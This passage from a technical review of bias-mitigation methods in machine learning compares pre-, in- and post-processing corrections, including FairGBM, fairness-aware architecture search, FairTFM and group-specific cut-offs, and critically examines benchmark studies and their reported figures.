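λ ← max(0, λ + step size × gap),

so the pressure builds for as long as the gap remains.

As with the reductions method, the theoretical guarantee applies to a random mixture of the models from every round. A boosted model contains all its earlier versions, so this mixture needs no extra storage. In practice, the final version alone often performs about as well.

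The table compares FairGBM with LightGBM, the boosting program it modifies, and with the reductions method applied to LightGBM. A fairness score of 100% means equal false-negative rates for men and women on the census data and equal false-positive rates across age groups on the bank's data. The last column gives the share of fraud caught when the bank blocks at most 5% of honest applicants.

| Method | Census: fairness | Census: accuracy | Census: training time | Bank: fairness | Bank: fraud caught |
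|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 74.6% | 81.1% | 1× | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 2.1× | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| Reductions, random mixture | 93.8% | 81.6% | 21.7× | – | – |
| Reductions, grid search | 65.8% | 81.8% | 9.6× | 98.4% | 23.7% |

The constraint's apparent gain in accuracy comes from how Cruz and colleagues selected the models. They trained 100 models per method and chose among them by a weighted sum of performance and fairness, which meant accepting lower performance from LightGBM to get better fairness. When they selected on accuracy alone, FairGBM, LightGBM and both reductions methods did about equally well on the census data.

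Each method could train 100 models, which allowed 100 settings for FairGBM but only ten runs of ten rounds each for the reductions methods. More rounds might have helped the reductions methods but would have made their training even longer. The difference in speed is therefore the more certain result. FairGBM's fairness fell only from 99.5% on the validation set to 99.3% on the test set, but the census dataset has 1.6 million rows, which makes overfitting unlikely.

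### Networks that memorise their training data

A network that fits every training label has no errors in either group, so it already satisfies equal losses, equal opportunity and equalised odds on its training data. Penalties for violating these criteria are therefore zero and have no effect. Nakkiran and Bansal's networks assigned labels to new cases in the same proportions as in their training data. If a large network used cover letters to memorise the firm's record and then treated new applicants this way, it would hire all qualified A applicants but only a third of qualified B applicants. A penalty for violating demographic parity would still apply during training, because a network that memorises the record has a 40-point gap in selection rates.

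Cherepanova and colleagues tested penalties on a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the area under the ROC curve separately for men and women, and the table shows the gap, averaged over the five conditions.

| Penalty applied to the training data | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
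| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The study concludes that penalties can make a network less fair on new cases. But the test set had only 234 images, too few to measure fairness gaps precisely. On the validation set, which had about 45,000 images that the network had not trained on, all the gaps were tiny with or without a penalty. The X-ray results are therefore better evidence that the penalties had little gap to remove than that penalties make networks less fair. Two of the penalties also targeted the network's decisions, while the study measured how well it ranked patients.

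Applying the penalties to held-out data instead of training data did not help either. The test gaps were between 0.054 and 0.091. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute these gaps to overfitting on the held-out set and to penalties that match the measured gap poorly.

Their face-recognition experiments are more convincing. These networks learn to separate people by the angle between their feature vectors, and the researchers required a larger angle for women, whom the network recognised less well. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on photographs of people outside it.

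Training against an adversary also failed to help women. Before the correction, a classifier could tell gender from the network's features 97% of the time. Training the network to make women's features look male widened the accuracy gap from 4.6 points to as much as 8.4. Making men's features look female narrowed it to 1.8, but accuracy fell for both groups, from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. By then the adversary gave every picture the same label, so it could no longer tell gender from the features, though a newly trained adversary might have.

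A constraint can also move the harm to another group. The equal-loss penalty cut the gap between men and women for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016 but widened the differences between age groups. The larger angle for women lowered accuracy on a second face dataset by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 points for Indian faces. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that large networks are prone to this because their decision boundaries are flexible.

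One response is to change the constrained objective so that fairness carries over better to new data. *FIFA* (2022) does this for classifiers trained on imbalanced data and can modify both versions of the reductions method. Another is to keep the network from memorising its training data. Stronger regularisation prevented memorisation in Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted networks but lowered their average accuracy somewhat.

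### Searching for a fairer architecture

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce bias in face recognition by changing the network itself. They first trained 29 existing architectures with different optimisers, learning rates and final layers, for a total of 355 runs. They used CelebA and VGGFace2, a larger collection of face photographs, both balanced by gender.

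A network makes an error when its closest match to a photograph shows someone else. The rank of a photograph is the number of photographs of other people that the network places closer to it than the nearest photograph of the same person. Rank disparity is the absolute difference between the average ranks for men and women. Among reasonably accurate networks, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate network would not reliably give the fairest one. The number of parameters had no significant correlation with fairness.

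They then searched for new designs based on the Dual Path Network, which had the lowest error on both datasets. Its repeating block has three operations. Each could use one of three filter sizes and normalise the signal before the filter, after it or not at all. That makes nine options for each operation, and 9³ = 729 architectures. The search also covered three final layers, three optimisers and a range of learning rates. A program called SMAC used earlier results to decide what to try next, and gave longer training runs only to promising candidates.

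The table shows the new networks, whose names begin with SMAC, beside existing ones. It also shows the effect of label flipping, which means deliberately mislabelling some training pictures of the group the network recognises better.

| Training data | Network | Error | Rank disparity | Error with flipping | Rank disparity with flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | 3.66% | 0.23 | 4.95% | 0.18 |
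| VGGFace2 | Dual Path Network | 3.56% | 0.27 | 5.87% | 0.32 |
| CelebA | SMAC_000 | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | SMAC_010 | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
| CelebA | SMAC_680 | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.6 | 13.56% | 2.70 |

Dooley and colleagues report that their networks beat the existing ones on both accuracy and fairness. On VGGFace2, whether they do depends on the Dual Path Network's correct error, which the paper gives as 3.56% in the main comparison but mostly as 3.98% in the appendix. The size of the improvement on CelebA is also uncertain, because the text gives ArcFace's error as 4.35%, not 11.30%.

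The disparity of 0.03 is the most striking figure, but it is probably the least reliable, because flipping labels more than doubled the disparity of the other two new networks on CelebA. An absolute difference can also come close to zero by chance, if a correction stops near the point where the advantage shifts from one group to the other.

The new networks did well on datasets they were not trained on. SMAC_301 was 96.6% accurate on a standard face-matching test, compared with 93.0% for the best Dual Path Network. On a dataset with a wide range of ages, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was 18.8 points, compared with 21.1 and 22.5 for two Dual Path Networks. Some of the search's benefit carried over to age even though it had optimised only for gender, but a large gap remained. On a dataset with race labels, no existing network was both more accurate than the new ones and fairer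 on any of five measures.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from architecture, because the search also tuned the training settings. On the face-matching test, the Dual Path Network scored 93.0% when trained with one optimiser and 78.7% with another, a far larger difference than the one between its better version and SMAC_301. The existing networks also ran at a few fixed learning rates, while the search could choose any value within a range. Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser affected results more than network depth did, which is another reason for caution.

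Tuning the original Dual Path Network as thoroughly as its successors would separate the effect of architecture from that of settings. Without that comparison, the results support searching over architecture and settings together, but not the paper's stronger claim that biases are inherent in architectures. The search method also matters, since two other methods found networks with rank disparities of 0.41 and 0.60 on VGGFace2, both worse than the original network's 0.27. The project used about 88,000 GPU hours, more than most developers could devote to a single application.

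### Fair tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model makes its predictions without further training, so a developer cannot add a penalty for each new task. Kenfack and colleagues instead built the correction into pretraining. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic tables and treated a randomly chosen feature in each table as the protected attribute. The model learned to predict the labels while an adversary, connected through a gradient reversal layer, was trained to predict the attribute. A weight λ sets the adversary's strength. A bank could then mark gender as the protected attribute in its own table and get corrected predictions without retraining the model. It would need to know the gender of past customers but not of new applicants.

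The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the same 120 census tasks that Kenfack and colleagues used to compare uncorrected models. FairPFN is an earlier foundation model designed to meet a causal definition of fairness.

| Model | Accuracy | Against TabPFNv2.5 | Against XGBoost | Against logistic regression | Selection-rate gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
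| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | −4.1 | −1.5 | +0.1 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | −5.9 | −3.3 | −1.7 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | −8.2 | −5.6 | −4.0 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | −8.0 | −5.4 | −3.8 | 4.3 | 7.8 |

The uncorrected models had selection-rate gaps of 11 to 12 points and equalised-odds gaps of 13 to 15. FairTFM's gaps at λ = 0.7 were roughly a third smaller, and its accuracy matched that of logistic regression. It was less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, but much of that difference probably comes from its small size, not from the correction. On ten tasks, a network of the same design trained without the adversary reached about the same final accuracy as FairTFM at λ = 0.7, but with wider gaps.

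The strongest setting, λ = 25, is harder to judge. FairTFM ranks people about as well as logistic regression does (the areas under the ROC curve are 0.731 and 0.733), but its decisions are four points less accurate. Its scores may be bunching on one side of the cut-off, which would give nearly everyone the same decision and by itself make the gaps between groups small. The selection rates in each group would show whether this is happening.

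The adversary removed information about the protected attribute from FairTFM's representation. Kenfack and colleagues tested this by training a new XGBoost model to predict the attribute from that representation, a check that would have been useful in the face-recognition study. The new model scored 0.542 at λ = 25, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.783 from the raw features.

On 12 further tasks from six other datasets, FairTFM at λ = 0.7 was 75.2% accurate with a selection-rate gap of 4.9 points. XGBoost alone was 78.0% accurate with a gap of 10.0 points. With the reductions method, XGBoost stayed about 78% accurate and had gaps between 6.2 and 7.2 points, whether the permitted gap was 1 point or 90. A limit of 90 points should hardly constrain the model, so the setting that Kenfack and colleagues varied may not have controlled the constraint as intended. The comparison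 is therefore weak evidence that FairTFM can reach smaller gaps than the reductions method. FairTFM's clearer advantage is convenience, since one pretrained model served all 12 tasks, while the reductions method required retraining for every task and setting.

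## Post-processing and benchmark comparisons of the three stages

Post-processing usually gives each group its own cut-off. At the invented firm, the tree of depth two gives a score of 1 to A applicants who passed the test, 0.33 to B applicants who passed, and 0 to everyone who failed. A cut-off of 0.5 for both groups rejects all of group B. If the firm lowers group B's cut-off to 0.3, it hires exactly the qualified people in both groups.

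The firm can find this cut-off without knowing who is qualified, because the rule that best fits its record is to hire everyone who passed, whether the firm requires equal selection rates or equal opportunity.

The method fails if the model does not distinguish B applicants who passed from those who failed. A model whose only input is group membership scores everyone in A at 0.6 and everyone in B at 0.2, so any cut-off accepts or rejects a whole group. To hire 60% of each group, the firm would have to pick people at random, and on average 240 of its 600 hires would be unqualified.

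### Corrections that use chance

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the standard correction for equalised odds. For a model that answers only yes or no, the correction sets four probabilities of acceptance, one for each combination of answer and group. For example, a person in group B whom the model rejects might get a 30% chance of acceptance. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes this as randomly flipping some of the model's answers. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives the four probabilities with the lowest expected error among those that equalise both error rates across groups. This requires only the frequency of each combination of answer, group and recorded outcome, not the features.

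Post-processing has more options when it can use scores instead of only binary predictions. Each cut-off gives a group a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate, and these pairs form the group's ROC curve. Choosing at random between two cut-offs can produce any pair on the straight line between their points. Equalised odds requires a single pair that every group can reach, so the group with the least informative scores limits the rates available to the others.

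At the firm, group A can reach the perfect pair of true and false positive rates, but group B cannot because many of its qualified applicants are recorded as correct rejections. Matching group B's best pair produces the same rule as training with an equalised-odds constraint. The rule hires everyone who passed and a random half of the group A applicants who failed. Correcting the tree after training therefore works as well here as constraining it during training.

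The random half creates a new inequality, because an A applicant who failed the test now has a 50% chance of a job while a B applicant who failed has none. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) makes the general objection that a correction can equalise error rates between groups and still offer people in one group odds that nobody in the other can get. Hardt and colleagues point out that equal opportunity does not require random cut-offs when the model returns a score.

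### What the base model must keep

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proves that post-processing can be far from optimal. In a version of the paper's example, half of all people have the positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome in 90% of cases and a test matches it in 80%, with independent errors. Group membership is more reliable when the two disagree, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule uses group alone. Because this rule's answers contain no information about the test, a correction based only on them must treat everyone alike to satisfy equalised odds, which gives an error rate of 50%. Using the test alone would also satisfy equalised odds, with an error rate of 20%.

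Scores can contain information that is missing from the decisions. In the same example, the true probability of a positive outcome is 97% for people in the favoured group who pass the test and 69% for those who fail. In the other group, the figures are 31% and 3%. A cut-off of 0.8 for the favoured group and 0.2 for the other therefore selects exactly the people who pass. The invented firm would also lose this kind of information if it bought the deeper tree from a vendor that returned only "hire" or "reject". Every B applicant would get the same answer, and the firm could match group A's 60% only by picking 240 of them at random, of whom about 96 would be unqualified.

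A model can also lose this information before it produces a score. Woodworth and colleagues' second example restricts the learner to linear models that use few features or have small weights. The best of these models uses group membership and ignores the test, even when it is trained to predict accurate probabilities, so post-processing can again do no better than chance.

The result for the two decision trees also holds on the firm's alternative record, in which hiring depended less on the test. The tree of depth one splits on group and scores every A applicant at 0.6 and every B applicant at 0.2, so no cut-off can separate qualified from unqualified applicants within a group. The tree of depth two scores A applicants at 0.75 if they passed and 0.375 if they failed, and B applicants at 0.25 and 0.125. Cut-offs of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B hire exactly the qualified people. A developer who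 plans to post-process therefore has a reason to choose the more flexible model, even if its uncorrected decisions are no fairer.

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities given features and group, post-processing produces a model close to the best that equalised odds allows. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) cites a bound by Woodworth and colleagues, under which the best correction's error rate is at most the base model's error rate plus its equalised-odds gap. A model with a 10% error rate and a 5-point gap can therefore reach equalised odds with an error rate of at most 15%. In the example where the rule uses group alone, the gap is 100 points, so the bound is at least 100% and places no limit on the error rate.

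Woodworth and colleagues propose constraining the model during training and then correcting it on fresh data. Finding the best constrained yes-or-no rule is computationally hard, so they also offer a looser constraint that makes training practical for linear models.

Checking the result takes a lot of data. To distinguish a fair model from one with an equalised-odds gap of α, with probability at least 1 − δ, their test is guaranteed to work if

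number of people > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² × share of the rarest combination of group and outcome).

Hired applicants from group B are the firm's rarest combination of group and outcome, at 8%. For a 10-point gap and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 129,000 applicants. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and an ordinary statistical test would need fewer. But with only 80 recorded hires in group B, a measured true-positive rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

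### Group membership at decision time

Using a different cut-off for each group requires knowing each new applicant's group, and some laws forbid using that information. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act bar American lenders from using characteristics such as race or gender in credit decisions, with narrow exceptions for age. Lenders must also tell applicants which factors led to a refusal.

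Employers face a more specific rule in the US Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the invented firm were American and its groups were racial, cut-offs of 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A would probably be illegal, even though they would select exactly the qualified people. Reweighing and training constraints need group membership only during training, provided that the finished model does not take it as an input. These laws cover American lending, housing and employment, so a developer elsewhere or in another field would have to check which rules apply.

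Franks and Miroshnikov, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, propose a form of post-processing that uses group membership only for tuning. It subtracts an adjustment from the original score:

new score = old score − (θ₀ + θ₁w₁(x) + … + θₘwₘ(x)),

where each w depends on the applicant's features x and not on group. For boosted trees, each w can be the output of one of the trees, so θ changes how much that tree contributes. The method chooses θ to minimise prediction loss plus a penalty on bias. The new score changes smoothly with θ, so gradient descent works despite the trees' yes-or-no splits, and a lender can produce a range of models with different levels of bias without growing any new trees.

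The penalty can measure the selection-rate gap averaged over all cut-offs, which helps when nobody has chosen a cut-off yet. For the firm's deeper tree, the gap is zero at any cut-off below one-third and 60 points at any cut-off above it, so the average is 40 points.

Suppose the firm removed the group column and trained boosted trees, some of which split on the test and others on street name, a proxy for group. The method could shrink the contribution of the street-name trees. It would be less able to separate the two signals if every tree mixed them, so the form of the base model matters here too. Franks and Miroshnikov report favorable trade-offs between bias and performance but also discuss the risk of overfitting, which grows with the number of adjustable trees.

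*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* adapts Hardt and colleagues' correction to a privacy-protected version of group membership. This reduces what the decision-maker learns about each person. It might not satisfy a law that bans any use of group membership, because the decision still depends on the privacy-protected version.

### Comparing stages from the same starting point

Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two errors distorted past comparisons between post-processing and methods that intervene earlier. These comparisons supported researchers' common assumption that such a simple correction must be worse.

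The first error is to compare methods that start from different base models. If a new training method uses boosted trees and the post-processing baseline uses logistic regression, the new method may score higher because boosted trees predict better. Cruz and Hardt remove this advantage by "unprocessing" each model, or choosing group-specific cut-offs for accuracy alone, with no fairness constraint. This recovers an unconstrained model from a constrained one. They can then post-process that model and compare the methods on the same base model.

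On the record, the firm's shallow tree is 84% accurate with no selection-rate gap, and its deeper tree is 92% accurate with a 60-point gap, so neither seems better overall. The shallow tree scores everyone who passed at 0.73, so raising group B's cut-off to 0.8 rejects the whole group and brings that tree's accuracy to 92% as well. When cut-offs can differ by group, the two trees offer the same choices between accuracy and equal selection rates.

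The second error is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Many training methods leave some gap, while researchers usually apply post-processing to remove it completely. Cruz and Hardt solve a linear program that allows a gap of up to r:

|FPR(A) − FPR(B)| ≤ r and |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| ≤ r,

where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. The value of r can matter a great deal. At the firm, exact equalised odds permits at most 72% accuracy on the record, while a gap of one-third permits 87%. A comparison that ignored this difference would credit a training method with 15 points of accuracy that came from a looser constraint.

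Cruz and Hardt paired boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression with two data-level methods and three in-processing methods, and also trained each type of model without correction. They tried 50 random settings for each of the 20 combinations in each of 11 test scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. The five main tasks used American census data on four racial groups. For each task, they selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without considering fairness, and then post-processed it for a range of permitted gaps between groups.

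On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The selected model was always a form of boosted trees. The random-mixture version of the reductions method, one of the strongest alternatives, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting.

The earlier stages may still matter despite this result. On three of the five main tasks, the selected model came from a fairness method, so the winning approach combined post-processing with an earlier intervention. On two of these tasks, the method was a data-level one that removes correlations with race, and on the third it was the grid-search version of the reductions method. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods had found more accurate scores. Chance may also have affected which models were selected, since many of them were probably almost equally accurate.

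The benchmark also treats the recorded labels as correct. This assumption is more reasonable for income or employment status in a census survey than for a manager's hiring decisions. At the invented firm, using the same procedure with equalised odds would result in hiring 120 people who failed the test. The finding therefore supports post-processing when the labels are trustworthy, the aim is equalised odds and the law permits group-specific cut-offs.

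Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They suggest that post-processing does well on tabular data because methods such as boosting produce scores close to the true probabilities. Image networks may not produce such scores, and no cut-off can restore information that a network failed to use because it relied on a simpler feature, as Shah and colleagues' networks did. Savani and colleagues' results on face photographs also favoured weight editing over post-processing, though the two methods were not compared on equal terms.

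Some evidence also supports adjusting cut-offs for image models. A looser cut-off would have prevented most of the false rejections of Central Asian faces in Ntung and colleagues' ResNet-18. Before relying on post-processing for an image or text model, a developer can measure how well the model's scores rank people within each group. If the ranking is poor in one group, moving that group's cut-off will mostly exchange one kind of error for another.

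### When there is little bias to remove

Post-processing has a more mixed record on smaller datasets. *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* took 40 models from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code, and ranked seven mitigation methods by how much they reduced the total of seven bias measures. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Stage | Method | Ten least biased models | Ten most biased models | All 40 models |
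|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-level | Reweighing | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Data-level | Feature repair | 3.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| In-processing | Adversary | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| In-processing | Penalty on prejudice | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Post-processing | Hardt and colleagues' correction | 5.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Post-processing | Calibrated version of that correction | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Post-processing | Reject option | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

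The reject option changes decisions only for people whose scores are near the cut-off, accepting those from the disadvantaged group and rejecting the others. If the invented firm applied it to scores between 0.3 and 0.7, the firm would hire the qualified B applicants and its decisions about group A would stay the same.

The paper reports that post-processing worked best on the five most biased models and increased bias in the five least biased. Its detailed rankings support the second claim for only three of the five least biased models. The reject option reduced bias in the fourth, and all three post-processing methods reduced it in the fifth, where Hardt and colleagues' correction ranked first.

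The pattern may also come from the datasets. Four of the five most biased models predict survival on the Titanic, while four of the five least biased predict credit risk in Germany. The eight Titanic models included logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, but all had the same three best methods in the same order: reject option, adversary, then Hardt and colleagues' correction. On the census data, Hardt and colleagues' correction failed to reduce total bias in any of the eight models. In this study, the dataset predicted the best method better than the type of model did.

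Small samples could explain why correcting a nearly fair model makes it worse. The German test sets had 300 people, of whom about 93 were women. A correction tuned on so few people can easily introduce a gap of several points, which matters much more when the original gap is two points than when it is 70. Cruz and Hardt tuned their cut-offs on at least about 120,000 people in each of their main tasks, which may be one reason post-processing did so much better there.

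Ranking methods by bias alone can also favor methods that make a model useless. For five of the eight German credit models, the adversary ranked first and five of the seven bias measures fell to exactly zero, but the published accuracy figures match those of a model that approves everyone. On the census data, the reject option ranked first for a logistic regression whose accuracy fell from 84.5% to 26.1%, close to the accuracy of predicting a high income for everyone. The paper's text mistakenly gives 26.1% as the size of the drop in accuracy.

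A post-processing method ranked first for 21 of the 40 models and reduced accuracy in every case. The paper reports an average reduction of 7.49%, but its figures for the individual models imply an average of about 13 percentage points.

Some models satisfy the chosen fairness measures without mitigation. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) compared 12 mitigation methods on seven health datasets. On records of diabetes patients in American hospitals, the six uncorrected models each met 9 to 11 of the 11 fairness criteria. The most accurate of them was right only 62% of the time, when always guessing the most common label would have been right 57% of the time. Criscuolo and colleagues take the results as evidence that strong performance and fairness can coexist, but a model that has learned little will often treat groups similarly.

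### Rankings under injected bias and different settings

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested how well mitigation methods withstand biased training data. They used Blum and Stangl's model of bias to remove up to 90% of the positive cases, the negative cases or both from the disadvantaged group. Separately, they flipped up to 90% of that group's positive labels. This gave 110 versions of each dataset. They trained on each version five times and tested on unaltered data.

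Many methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias in the data grew. Reweighing, an adaptive form of reweighing and the reductions method changed little, but they were not equally fair. On the COMPAS data, ordinary reweighing had a larger equalised-odds gap than the other two. Hardt and colleagues' correction also kept a fairly steady gap when people were missing from the data, except on the German credit data. A plain logistic regression trained on the original data was often more accurate and fairer than corrected models trained on biased data. Repairing the data, where possible, may therefore help more than choosing the right mitigation stage.

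The results for reweighing may not carry over to large neural networks, where the weights assigned to training examples can lose their influence. Sharma and colleagues used only logistic regression and a linear support vector machine as base models, and neither can memorise a large dataset.

Training settings can change the rankings as well. An earlier benchmark, which used a single set of training settings, ranked HSIC first. HSIC is an in-processing method that penalises statistical dependence between a model's predictions and group membership. Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, using seven in-processing methods and seven tabular datasets. They varied the batch size, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number and width of the network's layers. No method consistently performed best on the census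 data, and two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some settings.

HSIC did less well on COMPAS and the German credit data, where the batches were smallest. A plausible cause is that HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of cases within a batch, so it has less information when batches are small. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that usually did best failed to train properly, while two adversarial methods that had done poorly elsewhere achieved good fairness scores.

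When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best results for each method across all settings, several methods offered similar trade-offs on almost every dataset. They suggest choosing among these methods by other criteria, such as training time or arbitrariness. On the census data, 17% of people received conflicting decisions from uncorrected models of similar accuracy. A simple penalty on the selection-rate gap raised this share to 30%, and an adversarial method raised it to 47%. Two developers using the same adversarial method could therefore report similar fairness even though their models made different decisions about many people.

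### Which studies vary both model class and stage

The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort and colleagues, 2022) found that 70% of publications tested mitigation methods on a single classification model. Benchmarks tend to use more models. Criscuolo and colleagues list nine earlier comparisons, seven of which used at least three.

The number of models in a benchmark can overstate how much it reveals about the interaction between model class and mitigation stage, because in-processing often replaces the original model. For example, adversarial debiasing from a standard toolkit trains its own neural network whether the developer started with a random forest or a logistic regression, so the result doesn't show how in-processing affects random forests.

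| Study | Base models | Stages | Main gap in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Hardt | Boosted trees, random forests, neural networks, logistic regression | All three | Two of the three in-processing methods do not work with every base model |
| *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?* | 12 types | All three | In-processing replaces the base model, and the mix of types differs between datasets |
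| Criscuolo and colleagues | Logistic regression and five types based on trees | All three | In-processing replaces the base model |
| Sharma and colleagues | Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine | All three | No nonlinear base model |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Neural networks with one, two or four hidden layers | In-processing | No other stage or model class |

Criscuolo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in fairness between their six model types. This is weak evidence that model class does not matter, because five of the six use decision trees and some datasets were tiny. The sepsis data contained about 35 deaths, so each of the five test sets had about seven across both groups.

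Three methods usually did best across the fairness measures in their tests: optimised pre-processing (which randomly edits features and labels), a penalty on prejudice during training, and Hardt and colleagues' correction. On data about Alzheimer's disease, the uncorrected model, a variant of the random forest, was 83.7% accurate. Accuracy was 71.4% with optimised pre-processing, 82.8% with the penalty and 82.7% with Hardt and colleagues' correction. The penalty method trains a new model of a different type, so the comparison involves the unequal starting points that Cruz and Hardt warn about.

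Optimised pre-processing was also at a disadvantage because Criscuolo and colleagues had to convert every feature to a yes-or-no value and keep only the five most strongly related to the outcome. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the missing information. In a test on heart-attack patients, the model met more fairness criteria after this correction, 9 of 11, but the share of deaths it predicted fell from 96% to 36%, so a hospital would be unlikely to consider the change an improvement.

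Cruz and Hardt come closest to varying model class and stage independently. They combined the two data-level methods and the random-mixture version of the reductions method with all four base models, and post-processing can be applied to any model that returns scores. But their main results cover only the best model on each task, which was always a form of boosted trees. These results show which combination performed best, but not how much each model class gains from each stage.

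Woodworth and colleagues' examples suggest that post-processing should work better as a model becomes flexible enough to keep useful distinctions within each group. Reweighing should work worse once a model can memorise its labels, as Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest. None of the five benchmarks tests both predictions together, which would require training models of a range of sizes, up to networks that fit every label, on the same biased data and applying a correction at each stage for every model.
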